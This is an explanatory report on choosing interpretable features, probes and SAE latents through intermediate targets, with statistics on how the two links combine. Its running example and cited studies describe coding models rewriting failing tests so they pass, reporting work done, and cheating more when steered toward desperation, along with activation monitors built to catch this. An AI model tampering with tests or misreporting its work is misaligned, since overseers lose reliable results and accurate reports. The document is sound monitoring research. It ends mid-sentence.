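# Choosing interpretable features and probes by intermediate targets in neural networks

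## What does it mean to choose a feature by an intermediate target?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The network learns these calculations in training, and its developers usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the numbers inside the network. Much of this work has the practical aim of finding an internal signal that predicts what the network will do, such as whether a language model will give a wrong answer or cheat on a programming task.

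The obvious way to get a signal for a behaviour is to collect cases of the behaviour and fit the signal to them. Researchers can also fit the signal to an intermediate target, which is a named variable that they suppose lies somewhere between the input and the behaviour, such as a concept, a step in a calculation or a state that the model has inferred.

### Reading a signal from inside a network

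A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called the activation, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space (or, in the simplest case, a single unit of the network), and its value is how far the activation extends along that direction. For activation a and direction w, the value is F = w · a, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

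A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts a variable from activations. To build one, a researcher gathers inputs, labels each with the value of the variable, records the activations a, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · a + b separates the labels. Another method takes less computation. The researcher averages the activations over examples that show a concept and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across all emotions.

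The correspondence between directions and concepts is an empirical finding that holds only partially. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak claim, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak claim has good support, but the strong one fails for some models. How well a linear probe works also depends heavily on which variable the researcher chooses as its target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

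A probe that scores well shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers train additional probes on random labels as a control.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Each entry in the list is called an SAE latent and has its own direction in activation space. To name a latent, a researcher typically looks at the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

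Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the emotion research, reports that steering with the "desperate" direction made the model cheat more often on coding tasks it could not solve honestly, and steering with "calm" made it cheat less.

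Researchers usually measure how well a signal predicts with AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three runs of a model end in cheating and four do not. There are twelve ways to pair a cheating run with an honest one, and if the cheating run has the higher score in nine of those pairs, the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Ties count half, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, but their rarity matters a lot in practice. Suppose one run in a hundred is a cheat, and an alarm goes off in 90% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones. Over a thousand runs, it will produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

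### The chain from feature to behaviour

The first link is how well the feature F tracks the intermediate target M, and the second is how well M predicts the behaviour Y. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) formalises this chain as a model that estimates the probability of the concepts given the activations, and then the probability of the outcome given the estimated concepts. In this set-up, if Y depends heavily on concepts the model doesn't estimate, predictions made from the estimated ones may be less accurate than those of a model that can use everything in the activations.

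Suppose a company runs a coding model that repairs software, given a bug report and a set of tests. The model can edit any file, and in some runs it rewrites a failing test so that the test passes, then reports the job as done. This tampering is Y. The company's researchers suspect that it happens mainly when the model represents the task as impossible, so they choose that state as M. They write pairs of tasks, one solvable and one with contradictory requirements. Using these pairs and no examples of tampering, they train a linear probe to tell the two kinds of task apart from the model's activations. They then track the probe's score, F, while the model works.

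Even here, the labels don't measure M directly. M is whether the model represents the task as impossible, but the labels record whether the task is impossible, so a case would count as positive even if the model does not yet represent the contradiction. The example is still plausible. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers can separate questions a reasoning model will solve from those it won't, using its activations on the question before it starts reasoning.

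*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible coding tasks, made by altering the tests in two established benchmarks so that they conflict with the written specification. Some alterations change an expected value, and others add a second test that contradicts the first. A model can therefore pass only by cheating. The results give reason for caution about the second link. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one, which told it to stop and point out flawed tests. The tasks were equally impossible under both prompts. Zhong and colleagues did not measure what the model represented, but unless the strict prompt also changed that, someone who did not know the prompt could have predicted little about Y even from a perfect reading of M.

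*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to the invented probe. Its M is the state of a task going badly. The researchers had models write 1,774 short narratives, none involving cheating, about 50 everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or merging code. Some tasks went well and others badly, and the difference between the average activations for the two groups gave a "task badness" direction. The researchers then tracked this direction while models worked on impossible coding tasks. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rise in the signal before the first tampering separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. However, 73% of the runs without cheating also reached, at some point, the level at which cheating runs tampered. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction identified failing runs but did not distinguish those that would cheat. M was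 therefore readable in both models, but its relationship to Y differed.

### Three arrangements

Researchers put the chain together in different ways, and each way leaves something different to hope for.

In both the invented example and the task-badness work, a probe is trained on M and then used to watch for Y. Sharkey and colleagues describe this style of research as starting from a role and looking for the component that fills it. The researcher chooses the concept in advance and can measure the first link on held-out examples, but the second link remains a hypothesis until someone collects cases of Y.

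Other researchers start from the component. They take a large set of candidates, often SAE latents, keep those that best predict a target, and only then interpret them. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its pipeline fine-tunes one version of a model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary instructions, trains SAEs on the activations of both, and uses the latents to predict cheating. This measures how well the latents predict Y. If a researcher later names a heavily weighted latent "looks for a way around the test", the intermediate variable comes from that interpretation, which needs to be checked. There may also be no suitable latent, since Sharkey and colleagues observe that usually no small set of latents captures the concept a user has in mind.

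A concept bottleneck model builds intermediate targets into the network. It first computes a score for each named concept and then predicts the outcome from those scores. A bird classifier, for example, might score wing colour and beak shape and use those scores to predict the species. Because the prediction is computed only from the scores, they do influence the output, and anyone can read off how much each one contributed. However, a score called "wing colour" may also carry information about other things, a problem known as leakage.

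Predicting through named variables is older than language models. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, trace the idea to attribute-based image recognition, where Lampert and colleagues in 2009 split the task into two steps, from image to attributes and from attributes to class. Their system could recognise a kind of animal without any training pictures of it, provided that someone supplied a list of its attributes. Language researchers began using probes around 2015 to study what a trained network had learned, and Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their name and present form in 2020. The recent use of probes on language models to anticipate misconduct combines the two traditions, because the network was not built around concepts but the named variable must still help predict the outcome.

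### Why not train on the behaviour itself?

The most common reason is that examples of Y are scarce. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of a model cheating on programming problems. When their prompt said only that the tests were read-only, the model did not cheat in any of 160 attempts, and a larger collection later showed cheating in about 1% of runs. At that rate, collecting a hundred examples takes about ten thousand runs. Some behaviours that worry researchers have not occurred at all, so there are no examples to label.

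A state that leads up to tampering could also give some warning, whereas a signal fitted to the tampering itself may appear only once the tampering is under way. In Qwen, task badness in cheating runs diverged from its level in the other runs about five turns before the first edit to a test.

Labels of Y can also be hard to get. Zhong and colleagues note that standard benchmarks cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real solution, so researchers must rely on laborious manual inspection or unreliable judgments by language models. Labels of M are not always easier to get. Panousis and Marcos call the annotation of concepts in images strenuous, and many newer bottleneck models have a vision-language model estimate the concepts instead. But for an M like "the task is going badly" or "the task is impossible", the researcher can construct examples whose labels are already known.

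Another kind of reason to use an intermediate target is that people can reason about a named variable. Anthropic suggests that watching for a general state such as desperation, which could arise in many situations, might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours. A name also implies testable predictions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed their models a message giving the number of times a fix had failed and the number of seconds the test run had taken. Raising the number of failures raised task badness, up to about ten failures, but raising the number of seconds did not. A probe fitted to cheating has no such obvious test, because fitting it this way doesn't specify which variable it reads. The test checks only the first link.

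One objection to using an intermediate target is that a probe trained directly on Y needs no second link. Jiang and colleagues show that this direct approach can work well. They collected 173,561 programming runs from Qwen3-8B, had a stronger model judge most of them, and trained monitors on the results. Among the monitors that read only the activations computed while the model was writing its code, the best reached an average AUROC of 0.987 when comparing runs on the same problem. Combining several such readings with simple features of the finished files raised this to 0.997. The 0.77 for task badness is much lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and tasks. The task-badness figure also uses the turns before the cheat, while Jiang and colleagues read activations from the turn that produces the final code. Still, it would be surprising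 if a probe for M routinely beat a probe for Y where labels of Y are plentiful.

Two things weaken the objection. First, somebody has to decide what counts as Y. Jiang and colleagues compared monitors trained on every attempted shortcut with monitors trained only on shortcuts that fooled the grader. On problems with editable tests, the activation monitors trained on successful shortcuts had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at detecting attempts, so most ranked honest runs above cheating ones more often than not. Those trained on attempts scored 0.96 or higher. Success was a poor proxy for the behaviour, even though it had looked like a reasonable definition of it.

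The source of the labels also matters. The model cheated in about a fifth of the training runs because the prompt told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Users of a monitor trained on these runs must hope that cheating looks the same in the model's internals when the prompt doesn't permit it. That is probably a smaller inference than the one from "impossible" to "will tamper", but it is the same kind of inference. Where good labels of Y exist, any probe for M should be compared with a baseline probe trained on those labels.

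## How are features and probes selected in practice?

After choosing an intermediate target M, such as the state "this task is impossible" in the invented coding example, researchers need to find a feature that tracks it. They usually subtract average activations, train a linear probe, search through the latents of an SAE, or swap activations between two inputs and keep whichever feature changes the output as predicted. Swapping takes much more preparation than the other methods, but it is the only one of the four that tests whether changing the feature changes the output.

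### Averages and linear probes

A difference of means requires no optimisation, only labels for which texts have M and which don't. Each text has an activation for every token, so the researcher first reduces these to one vector per text, for example by averaging over the tokens or taking the last token's activation. The researcher then averages the vectors for texts with M (μ₁) and for texts without it (μ₀), and subtracts them to get a single direction, d = μ₁ − μ₀.

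The trouble is that d contains every average difference between the two sets, including those that have nothing to do with M. In the coding example, the impossible tasks might have longer descriptions, because it takes an extra sentence to state a contradiction. The direction would then partly measure length. The best protection is to write the texts in pairs that differ only in M. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can estimate a direction for the confounding variable, for example by subtracting the average for short solvable tasks from the average for long solvable ones. After scaling this direction to length 1 and calling it c, the researcher removes it from d:

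d′ = d − (d · c)c

If d = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), then d′ = (0, 4), and moving an activation along c no longer changes the feature's value. With several confounds, the researcher makes their directions perpendicular to one another and removes each in turn. (Subtracting the overall mean in the emotion research has a similar purpose, since it removes whatever the stories have in common.) Removing confound directions only deals with confounds that someone has thought of, and it also removes part of M if the network's direction for M lies partly along c.

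A linear probe uses the same labels but fits the direction to them. It estimates the probability of M as p = σ(w · a + b), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give this form for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct, and only the labels need to change for it to predict M. The researcher chooses w and b to minimise

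average of −[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where m is 1 for texts with M and 0 for the rest. The average is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. The procedure returns w and b, and so gives a probability as well as a direction. It often predicts better than a difference of means because it takes account of variation within each group. If the groups differ on average along some direction but texts within each group vary widely along it, the probe gives it little weight.

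Regularisation matters because activations have so many dimensions. With 200 texts and activations of 4,096 numbers, an unregularised probe can almost always separate the texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researcher therefore tries several values of the regularisation strength λ and keeps the one that works best on texts not used to fit the probe. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token. Huang and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose these by rules of thumb, such as taking the last token of the prompt or the last layer.

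### Choosing among SAE latents

An SAE provides tens of thousands of candidate latents, so the researcher can search through them instead of fitting a new direction. The search uses the same labels as before, and its simplest form scores each latent separately.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that selects latents automatically. It records one value per latent for each prompt, rescales the values, and takes logarithms so that a few very large activations don't dominate. For each latent, it then uses a rank-sum test to check whether the values in one group of prompts tend to be higher than those in the rest. The test statistic divided by the number of cross-group prompt pairs is the AUROC. The system adjusts the results for the number of latents tested, discards latents whose difference is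 reliable but tiny, and ranks the others by a score that favours strong and specific separation. It returns a list of latents with the prompts that activate them most. This first search is deliberately permissive, so a language model then screens the candidates and keeps only 0.2% to 4% of them.

Another way to score a latent is to treat it as a yes-or-no detector of a property. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) compares the texts on which a latent is active with the texts that have the property. Suppose 100 texts have the property and the latent is active on 60 texts, 48 of which have it. The latent's precision is 48/60, or 0.8, and its recall is 48/100, or 0.48. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.48 / (0.8 + 0.48) = 0.6. The paper interprets each latent as the property for which its F1 score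 is highest.

Scoring latents separately works badly when several of them represent M together. The top ten may be near-copies of one another, or each may capture only part of M. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, SAEs trained on sentences from a single task split binary concepts into many latents, often without a clear meaning.

L1-regularised regression, or the Lasso, predicts M from a weighted sum of all the latents. It minimises the prediction error plus λ Σ|βⱼ|, where βⱼ is the weight on latent j. The L1 penalty pulls each weight towards zero with constant strength, so any latent that contributes too little gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared penalty in the probe above pulls less as a weight shrinks, so weights become small but rarely reach zero. The Lasso therefore produces a short list of weighted latents, which the researcher can shorten further by raising λ.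 HypotheSAEs, a method for generating hypotheses from text data, selects latents this way. When two latents are nearly identical, the Lasso may keep either one, and a slightly different sample of texts can change which. A latent's absence from the list is therefore only weak evidence that it is unrelated to M.

### Selecting by intervention

A feature can pass all of these tests without affecting anything the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe difference of means and linear probes as having "representation-only" objectives, because the fit doesn't account for how changing the activation would change the output. The rankings and the Lasso don't account for this either. Selection by intervention includes this effect in the objective.

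The researcher begins with a causal model, here a small algorithm that might describe how the network solves a task. M is one of the algorithm's variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesis is that the network adds the units, works out whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but replace the carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, it gives 32.

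Next, the researcher does the same to the network. The researcher runs it on 17 + 25 (the base input) but sets the candidate feature to the value it takes on 30 + 47 (the source input). If the output changes to 32, this is evidence that the feature encodes the carry. Each labeled example is therefore a pair of inputs and the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. Instead of labeling texts, the researcher has to write an algorithm that gives an exact answer.

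Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. Let r_base and r_source be the activations for the two inputs at some layer and token, and let Q be a matrix with k rows, each a direction of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. The new activation is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The first term keeps everything in the base activation that lies outside the k directions, and the second fills in those directions from the source. With a single direction q, this simplifies to r_new = r_base + (q · r_source − q · r_base) q, which simply overwrites the feature's value. The network continues its calculation from r_new, and DAS adjusts Q, with the network's own weights frozen, to minimise

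ℓ(Q) = average over pairs of −log P(y* | base input, r_new)

where y* is the output the algorithm predicts and P is the probability the network gives it after the swap. DAS returns a subspace, which may have many dimensions. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry and half of the whole activation for the answer token in multiple-choice questions. The standard score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

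Like DAS, desiderata-based masking learns what to swap, but it selects from features that already exist, such as SAE latents or individual dimensions of the activation. Each feature gets a mask value mⱼ between 0 and 1, and the swap sets the feature to (1 − mⱼ) times its base value plus mⱼ times its source value. Training uses the same kind of loss as DAS and gradually forces the mask values towards 0 or 1, which yields a set of features to swap.

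The results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Mueller and colleagues first tried pairs of sums that differed in the carry, and DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. But in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so a subspace holding the tens digit would have passed just as well. With randomly chosen pairs, DAS failed completely. Including many pairs in which the swap should change nothing can also inflate a method's score, since a method that has found nothing will get all of those right. *PLOT* (2026) therefore uses separate test sets for pairs in which the source input changes the variable's value and pairs in which it doesn't, though its main accuracy figures are averages over both kinds of set.

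The need for an algorithm is a bigger obstacle when the behaviour is tampering with tests, as in this report's first example. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that existing methods all need a runnable causal model and a curated list of prompt pairs. These are feasible for addition, but nobody can write down which edit a coding model should make once its belief that a task is impossible has changed.

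### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and input pairs. Part of it tests how well methods locate a specified intermediate variable. The tasks in this part include multiple-choice questions about colours and school science, two-digit addition, and facts about cities. In another task, GPT-2 Small must complete sentences with the right person's name. For each task, the researchers propose a causal model and drop the inputs that the network gets wrong. They then search for the variable at every layer and a few token positions, except in the name task, where they search only four attention heads that earlier research had identified.

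The researchers compared DAS, which learns its own directions, with masks over three kinds of existing feature: the raw dimensions of the activation, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and latents from public SAEs. As a baseline, they swapped the whole activation. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

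| Variable | DAS | Raw dimensions | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
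| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS comes first in every row, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its features for the variable in question. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point. They also tested SAE latents and raw dimensions on eight variables in Llama and the same eight in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. Raw dimensions had the higher average over layers in all 16 cases, though sometimes by only a point. This may be because an SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, and the benchmark leaves the part it misses at its base value. If some of M is in that part, no choice of latents can swap it.

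For the city facts, about half the swaps should leave the output unchanged, so a method that did nothing would score roughly 50%. The average of 58% for a city's country is only slightly better. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance and the Llama results as faint. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, in which case no selection method could find it.

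An earlier comparison also favoured features built from labels. Makelov and colleagues built features in GPT-2 Small from labelled attributes of sentences, such as which name comes first, and compared them with SAE latents on the name-completion task. The SAEs contained interpretable latents, but these gave less control over the model's output than the features built from labels.

Later work has raised some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. One team entered two non-linear extensions of DAS, and in Llama both raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to at least 83%. The one extension tested on the carry made no difference there (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can learn to compute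 the variable itself, even if the network doesn't, so a higher score may be weaker evidence about the network.

Methods other than SAEs can also find features without labels. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into thousands of regions and find the main directions of variation within each. Their method beat the masking baseline on five of eight benchmark tasks and was often competitive with DAS. So the weak results for SAE latents don't show that unsupervised features in general represent intermediate variables poorly.

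Even for standard DAS, part of a high score can come from the training. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied tasks in which a successful swap should produce the source input's own answer. In these tasks, swapping the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a movie-review task, swapping a single direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole activation. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so in the full swap, the rest of the activation must have moved the answer back about two units for every three that the learned direction moved it forward.

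The usual DAS loss rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer, so training favors such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the loss to target the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A stronger effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that a feature isolates M better. This doesn't undermine DAS's lead over the whole activation in the table, because many of the benchmark's pairs require the swap to change one variable and leave others alone, which swapping the whole activation cannot do.

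Masks need a similar check, since swapping many features at once usually changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size.

### Picking the best of many

All of these procedures involve choosing a winner, and this makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose we have 200 texts labelled for M and an SAE with 16,384 latents, none of which has anything to do with M. The correlation between any one latent and the labels will still differ a little from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√200, or 0.07. But we are looking at the largest of 16,384 such correlations. For N independent latents and n texts, it will be roughly

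√(2 ln N / n) = √(2 × 9.70 / 200) ≈ 0.31

Noise alone should give the best of 16,384 latents a correlation of about 0.3, although a single latent picked in advance would reach that by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. The formula assumes that the latents are independent and roughly normally distributed, which is only approximately true of SAE latents. Doubling the number of latents raises the expected correlation only to 0.32, while using 800 texts instead of 200 halves it to 0.16.

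The same bias arises whenever someone tries many layers, tokens or settings and reports the best result. So the best-layer figures in the table above are probably a little high, particularly for the colour questions, whose public test set has only 50 items.

The simplest remedy is to select the latent on one set of texts and measure it once on a held-out set. In the example above, the winning latent's correlation would fall from 0.3 to about zero, give or take 0.07. This works only if the held-out texts play no part in the selection. If the researcher tests fifty latents on them and keeps the best, the bias returns on a smaller scale. Held-out data also can't reveal a confound present in both sets, such as impossible tasks having longer descriptions.

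A researcher who wants a list of latents, not just the best one, needs to know how many are flukes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the latents kept. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and keeps the first k latents. Here N is the number of latents and q is the share of flukes the researcher will tolerate. With q = 0.1 and N = 16,384, a latent kept on its own would need a p-value below about 0.000006, so our chance correlation of 0.3, with a p-value of roughly 0.00002, would not be kept.

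Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix invalid p-values. For example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can group prompts by clustering their activations. If it then tests the same activations for differences between the groups, it will almost certainly find some, because the clustering put prompts with different activations in different groups.

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate in another way, by giving each latent a fake competitor. The method has four steps:

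1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents, so that exchanging a latent with its knockoff would leave the statistics of the data unchanged.
2. Fit one model, such as an L1-regularised regression, that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs together.
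3. For each latent, compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold τ for which (1 + the number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −τ) divided by (the number with Wⱼ ≥ τ) is at most q, and keep the latents with Wⱼ ≥ τ.

The last step works because an irrelevant latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance.

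*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The target was whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative. Enkhbayar used 4,096 labelled sentences, kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents with the highest average activation, and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of the 512. Some were active on most sentences, but one of the strongest was active on only 5%, so a latent can be informative even if it is rarely active.

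The study shows that the method is practical, but its evidence doesn't fully support its conclusions. The paper describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations, but knockoffs limit false discoveries but not misses, and a latent can go unselected because its signal is weak. Knockoffs also test whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents, so two near-copies that both track sentiment could both go unselected. The paper also calls latents with strongly negative scores "actively misleading", although the method relies on irrelevant latents getting negative scores by chance.

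The guarantee itself is also uncertain, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents followed a normal distribution, while SAE latents are typically zero on most inputs. The 10% limit holds only to the extent that this approximation does. It also applies to the average over repeated samples, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false discoveries. The filter for high average activation removed more than 98% of the latents before the test, and a latent for an unusual state such as "this task is impossible" might well have been among them. Enkhbayar reports the resulting classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on the sentences used to fit it, so we don't know how well the selected latents predict sentiment in new text.

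## When does tracking the intermediate target mean predicting the behaviour?

A probe F may not predict the behaviour Y even if it tracks M well on held-out texts and runs with M end in Y more often than runs without it. Whether F predicts Y depends on how strong these two links are, and on what F and Y have in common apart from M.

### How the two links combine

Let a be the correlation between F and M (the first link), and b the correlation between M and Y (the second link). To keep the algebra short, we can rescale all three variables to have mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves the correlations unchanged. Then we split F and Y into the part that a straight line in M predicts and a remainder:

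F = aM + u

Y = bM + v

The remainders u and v are uncorrelated with M and have variances 1 − a² and 1 − b². After the rescaling, the correlation between F and Y is just the average of F × Y. Multiplying out the two lines gives ab times the average of M², which is 1, plus two cross terms that average zero, plus the average of uv. That last average is the correlation between u and v, which we can call p, times their standard deviations. So

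r(F,Y) = ab + p·√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The first term is F's predictive power through M. The second comes from everything else that F and Y share, and p is their partial correlation given M, the correlation left after we subtract from each what M predicts linearly. In the tampering example, p would be positive if the probe for "this task is impossible" also responded to repeated test failures, and repeated failures led to tampering even on solvable tasks. It would be negative if prompts that warn about flawed tests raised the probe's score and discouraged tampering.

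Since p lies between −1 and 1, a and b alone limit r(F,Y) to a range. When a and b are positive, the whole range is above zero only if ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling a²b² gives a² + b² > 1. If the two links are equally strong, each must exceed about 0.71.

| r(F,M) | r(M,Y) | r(F,Y) if p = 0 | Possible range of r(F,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
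| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.12 to 0.50 |

A better probe helps little when M is only weakly correlated with the behaviour. In the last row, even a perfect reading of M would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the behaviour.

Statisticians have long known that positive correlation is not transitive. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) applies this to results from separate studies and works out which values of the two known correlations guarantee a given level of the third. Good Morning America retells an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees players with more than 300 at-bats, those with more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs were negatively correlated.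 A likely reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength. Good hitters get more of both, but between two players with the same number of hits, the one with more triples probably has fewer home runs, which makes p strongly negative.

If both links are 0.6, the probe's correlation with Y turns negative only when p falls below −0.56, which would take a strong confound. The forum post *When is correlation transitive?* argues that for "generic" variables, when two correlations are positive, the third tends to be positive too. By the identity, if p is as likely to be negative as positive, r(F,Y) will be ab on average. But a researcher has one particular probe, and the same confound will bias it in the same direction on every run.

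The identity also can't replace a test on the behaviour. A researcher can measure a and b on separate datasets from the same population, but measuring p requires F, M and Y on the same runs, and anyone who has those can calculate r(F,Y) directly. The identity is most useful before such data exist, when a researcher can use it to calculate the range of possible results and how large a confound would have to be to spoil them.

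### When the feature adds nothing beyond M

If the probe is just a noisy reading of M, it adds no information about Y once M is known, so F and Y are independent given M. When M is a yes/no variable, this makes p zero, and the correlation between F and Y is the product of the F-M and M-Y correlations. For example, correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56.

With three or more levels of M, the same independence is not enough. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014) give a counterexample in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, which we can adapt to coding tasks. Let M be 0 for easy tasks, 1 for hard ones and 2 for impossible ones, and suppose the model tampers in 10% of runs on easy or hard tasks and 90% of runs on impossible ones. Suppose also that every task that sets off the probe is hard, while 60% of the others are easy and 40% are impossible. The average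 of M is 1 when the probe goes off and 0.8 when it doesn't, so the first link is positive, and so is the second. But the model tampers in only 10% of the runs that set off the probe, compared with 42% of those that don't.

The probe in this example provides no information about Y beyond what M provides. But the rate of tampering doesn't rise in a straight line with M, so subtracting a straight line removes only part of M's influence. If the probe fires in half of all runs, p is about −0.55. This problem doesn't arise when M is a yes/no variable, because a straight line can always pass through two points.

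For variables with more levels, Jiang, Ding and Geng prove that a stricter condition on the link between F and M is enough. As F rises, the whole distribution of M must shift upwards, so that M becomes at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. If F and Y are also independent given M, and the average of Y never falls as M rises, then the average of Y can't fall as F rises. A researcher with a graded M should therefore look at how M is distributed at each level of the probe's score, because the correlation alone doesn't show whether the whole distribution shifts upwards.

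There is a similar rule for AUROC. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) relates a classifier's ranking error on corrupted labels to its error on clean ones. We can treat Y as a corrupted label for a yes/no M. Let s₁ be the share of runs with the behaviour that have M, and s₀ the share of runs without the behaviour that have M. If F adds nothing beyond M, then

AUROC for Y − 0.5 = (s₁ − s₀) × (AUROC for M − 0.5)

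Suppose 80% of tampering runs and 30% of honest runs involve impossible tasks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting impossible tasks then has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.73, for detecting tampering. A perfect probe for impossibility would reach only 0.75. Any higher figure must come from information in the probe's score beyond whether the task is impossible.

### A latent between a concept and a target

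Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, prove a result of the same kind for verbal descriptions. Their method, HypotheSAEs, searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict a target variable, such as which wording in a headline goes with more clicks. An SAE latent stands in the middle. The researchers measure how well the latent predicts the target and how closely a verbal concept matches the latent, and want to know how well the concept itself will predict the target. (The targets are facts about readers, diners and politicians rather than a network's behaviour, but the chain has the same form.)

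Let Z be 1 when the latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when the text contains the concept. The separation score S is the difference in the average target between texts with and without the property:

S(Z) = |average of Y when Z = 1 − average of Y when Z = 0|

S(C) has the same definition with C in place of Z. The second quantity measures infidelity, or how badly the concept describes the latent:

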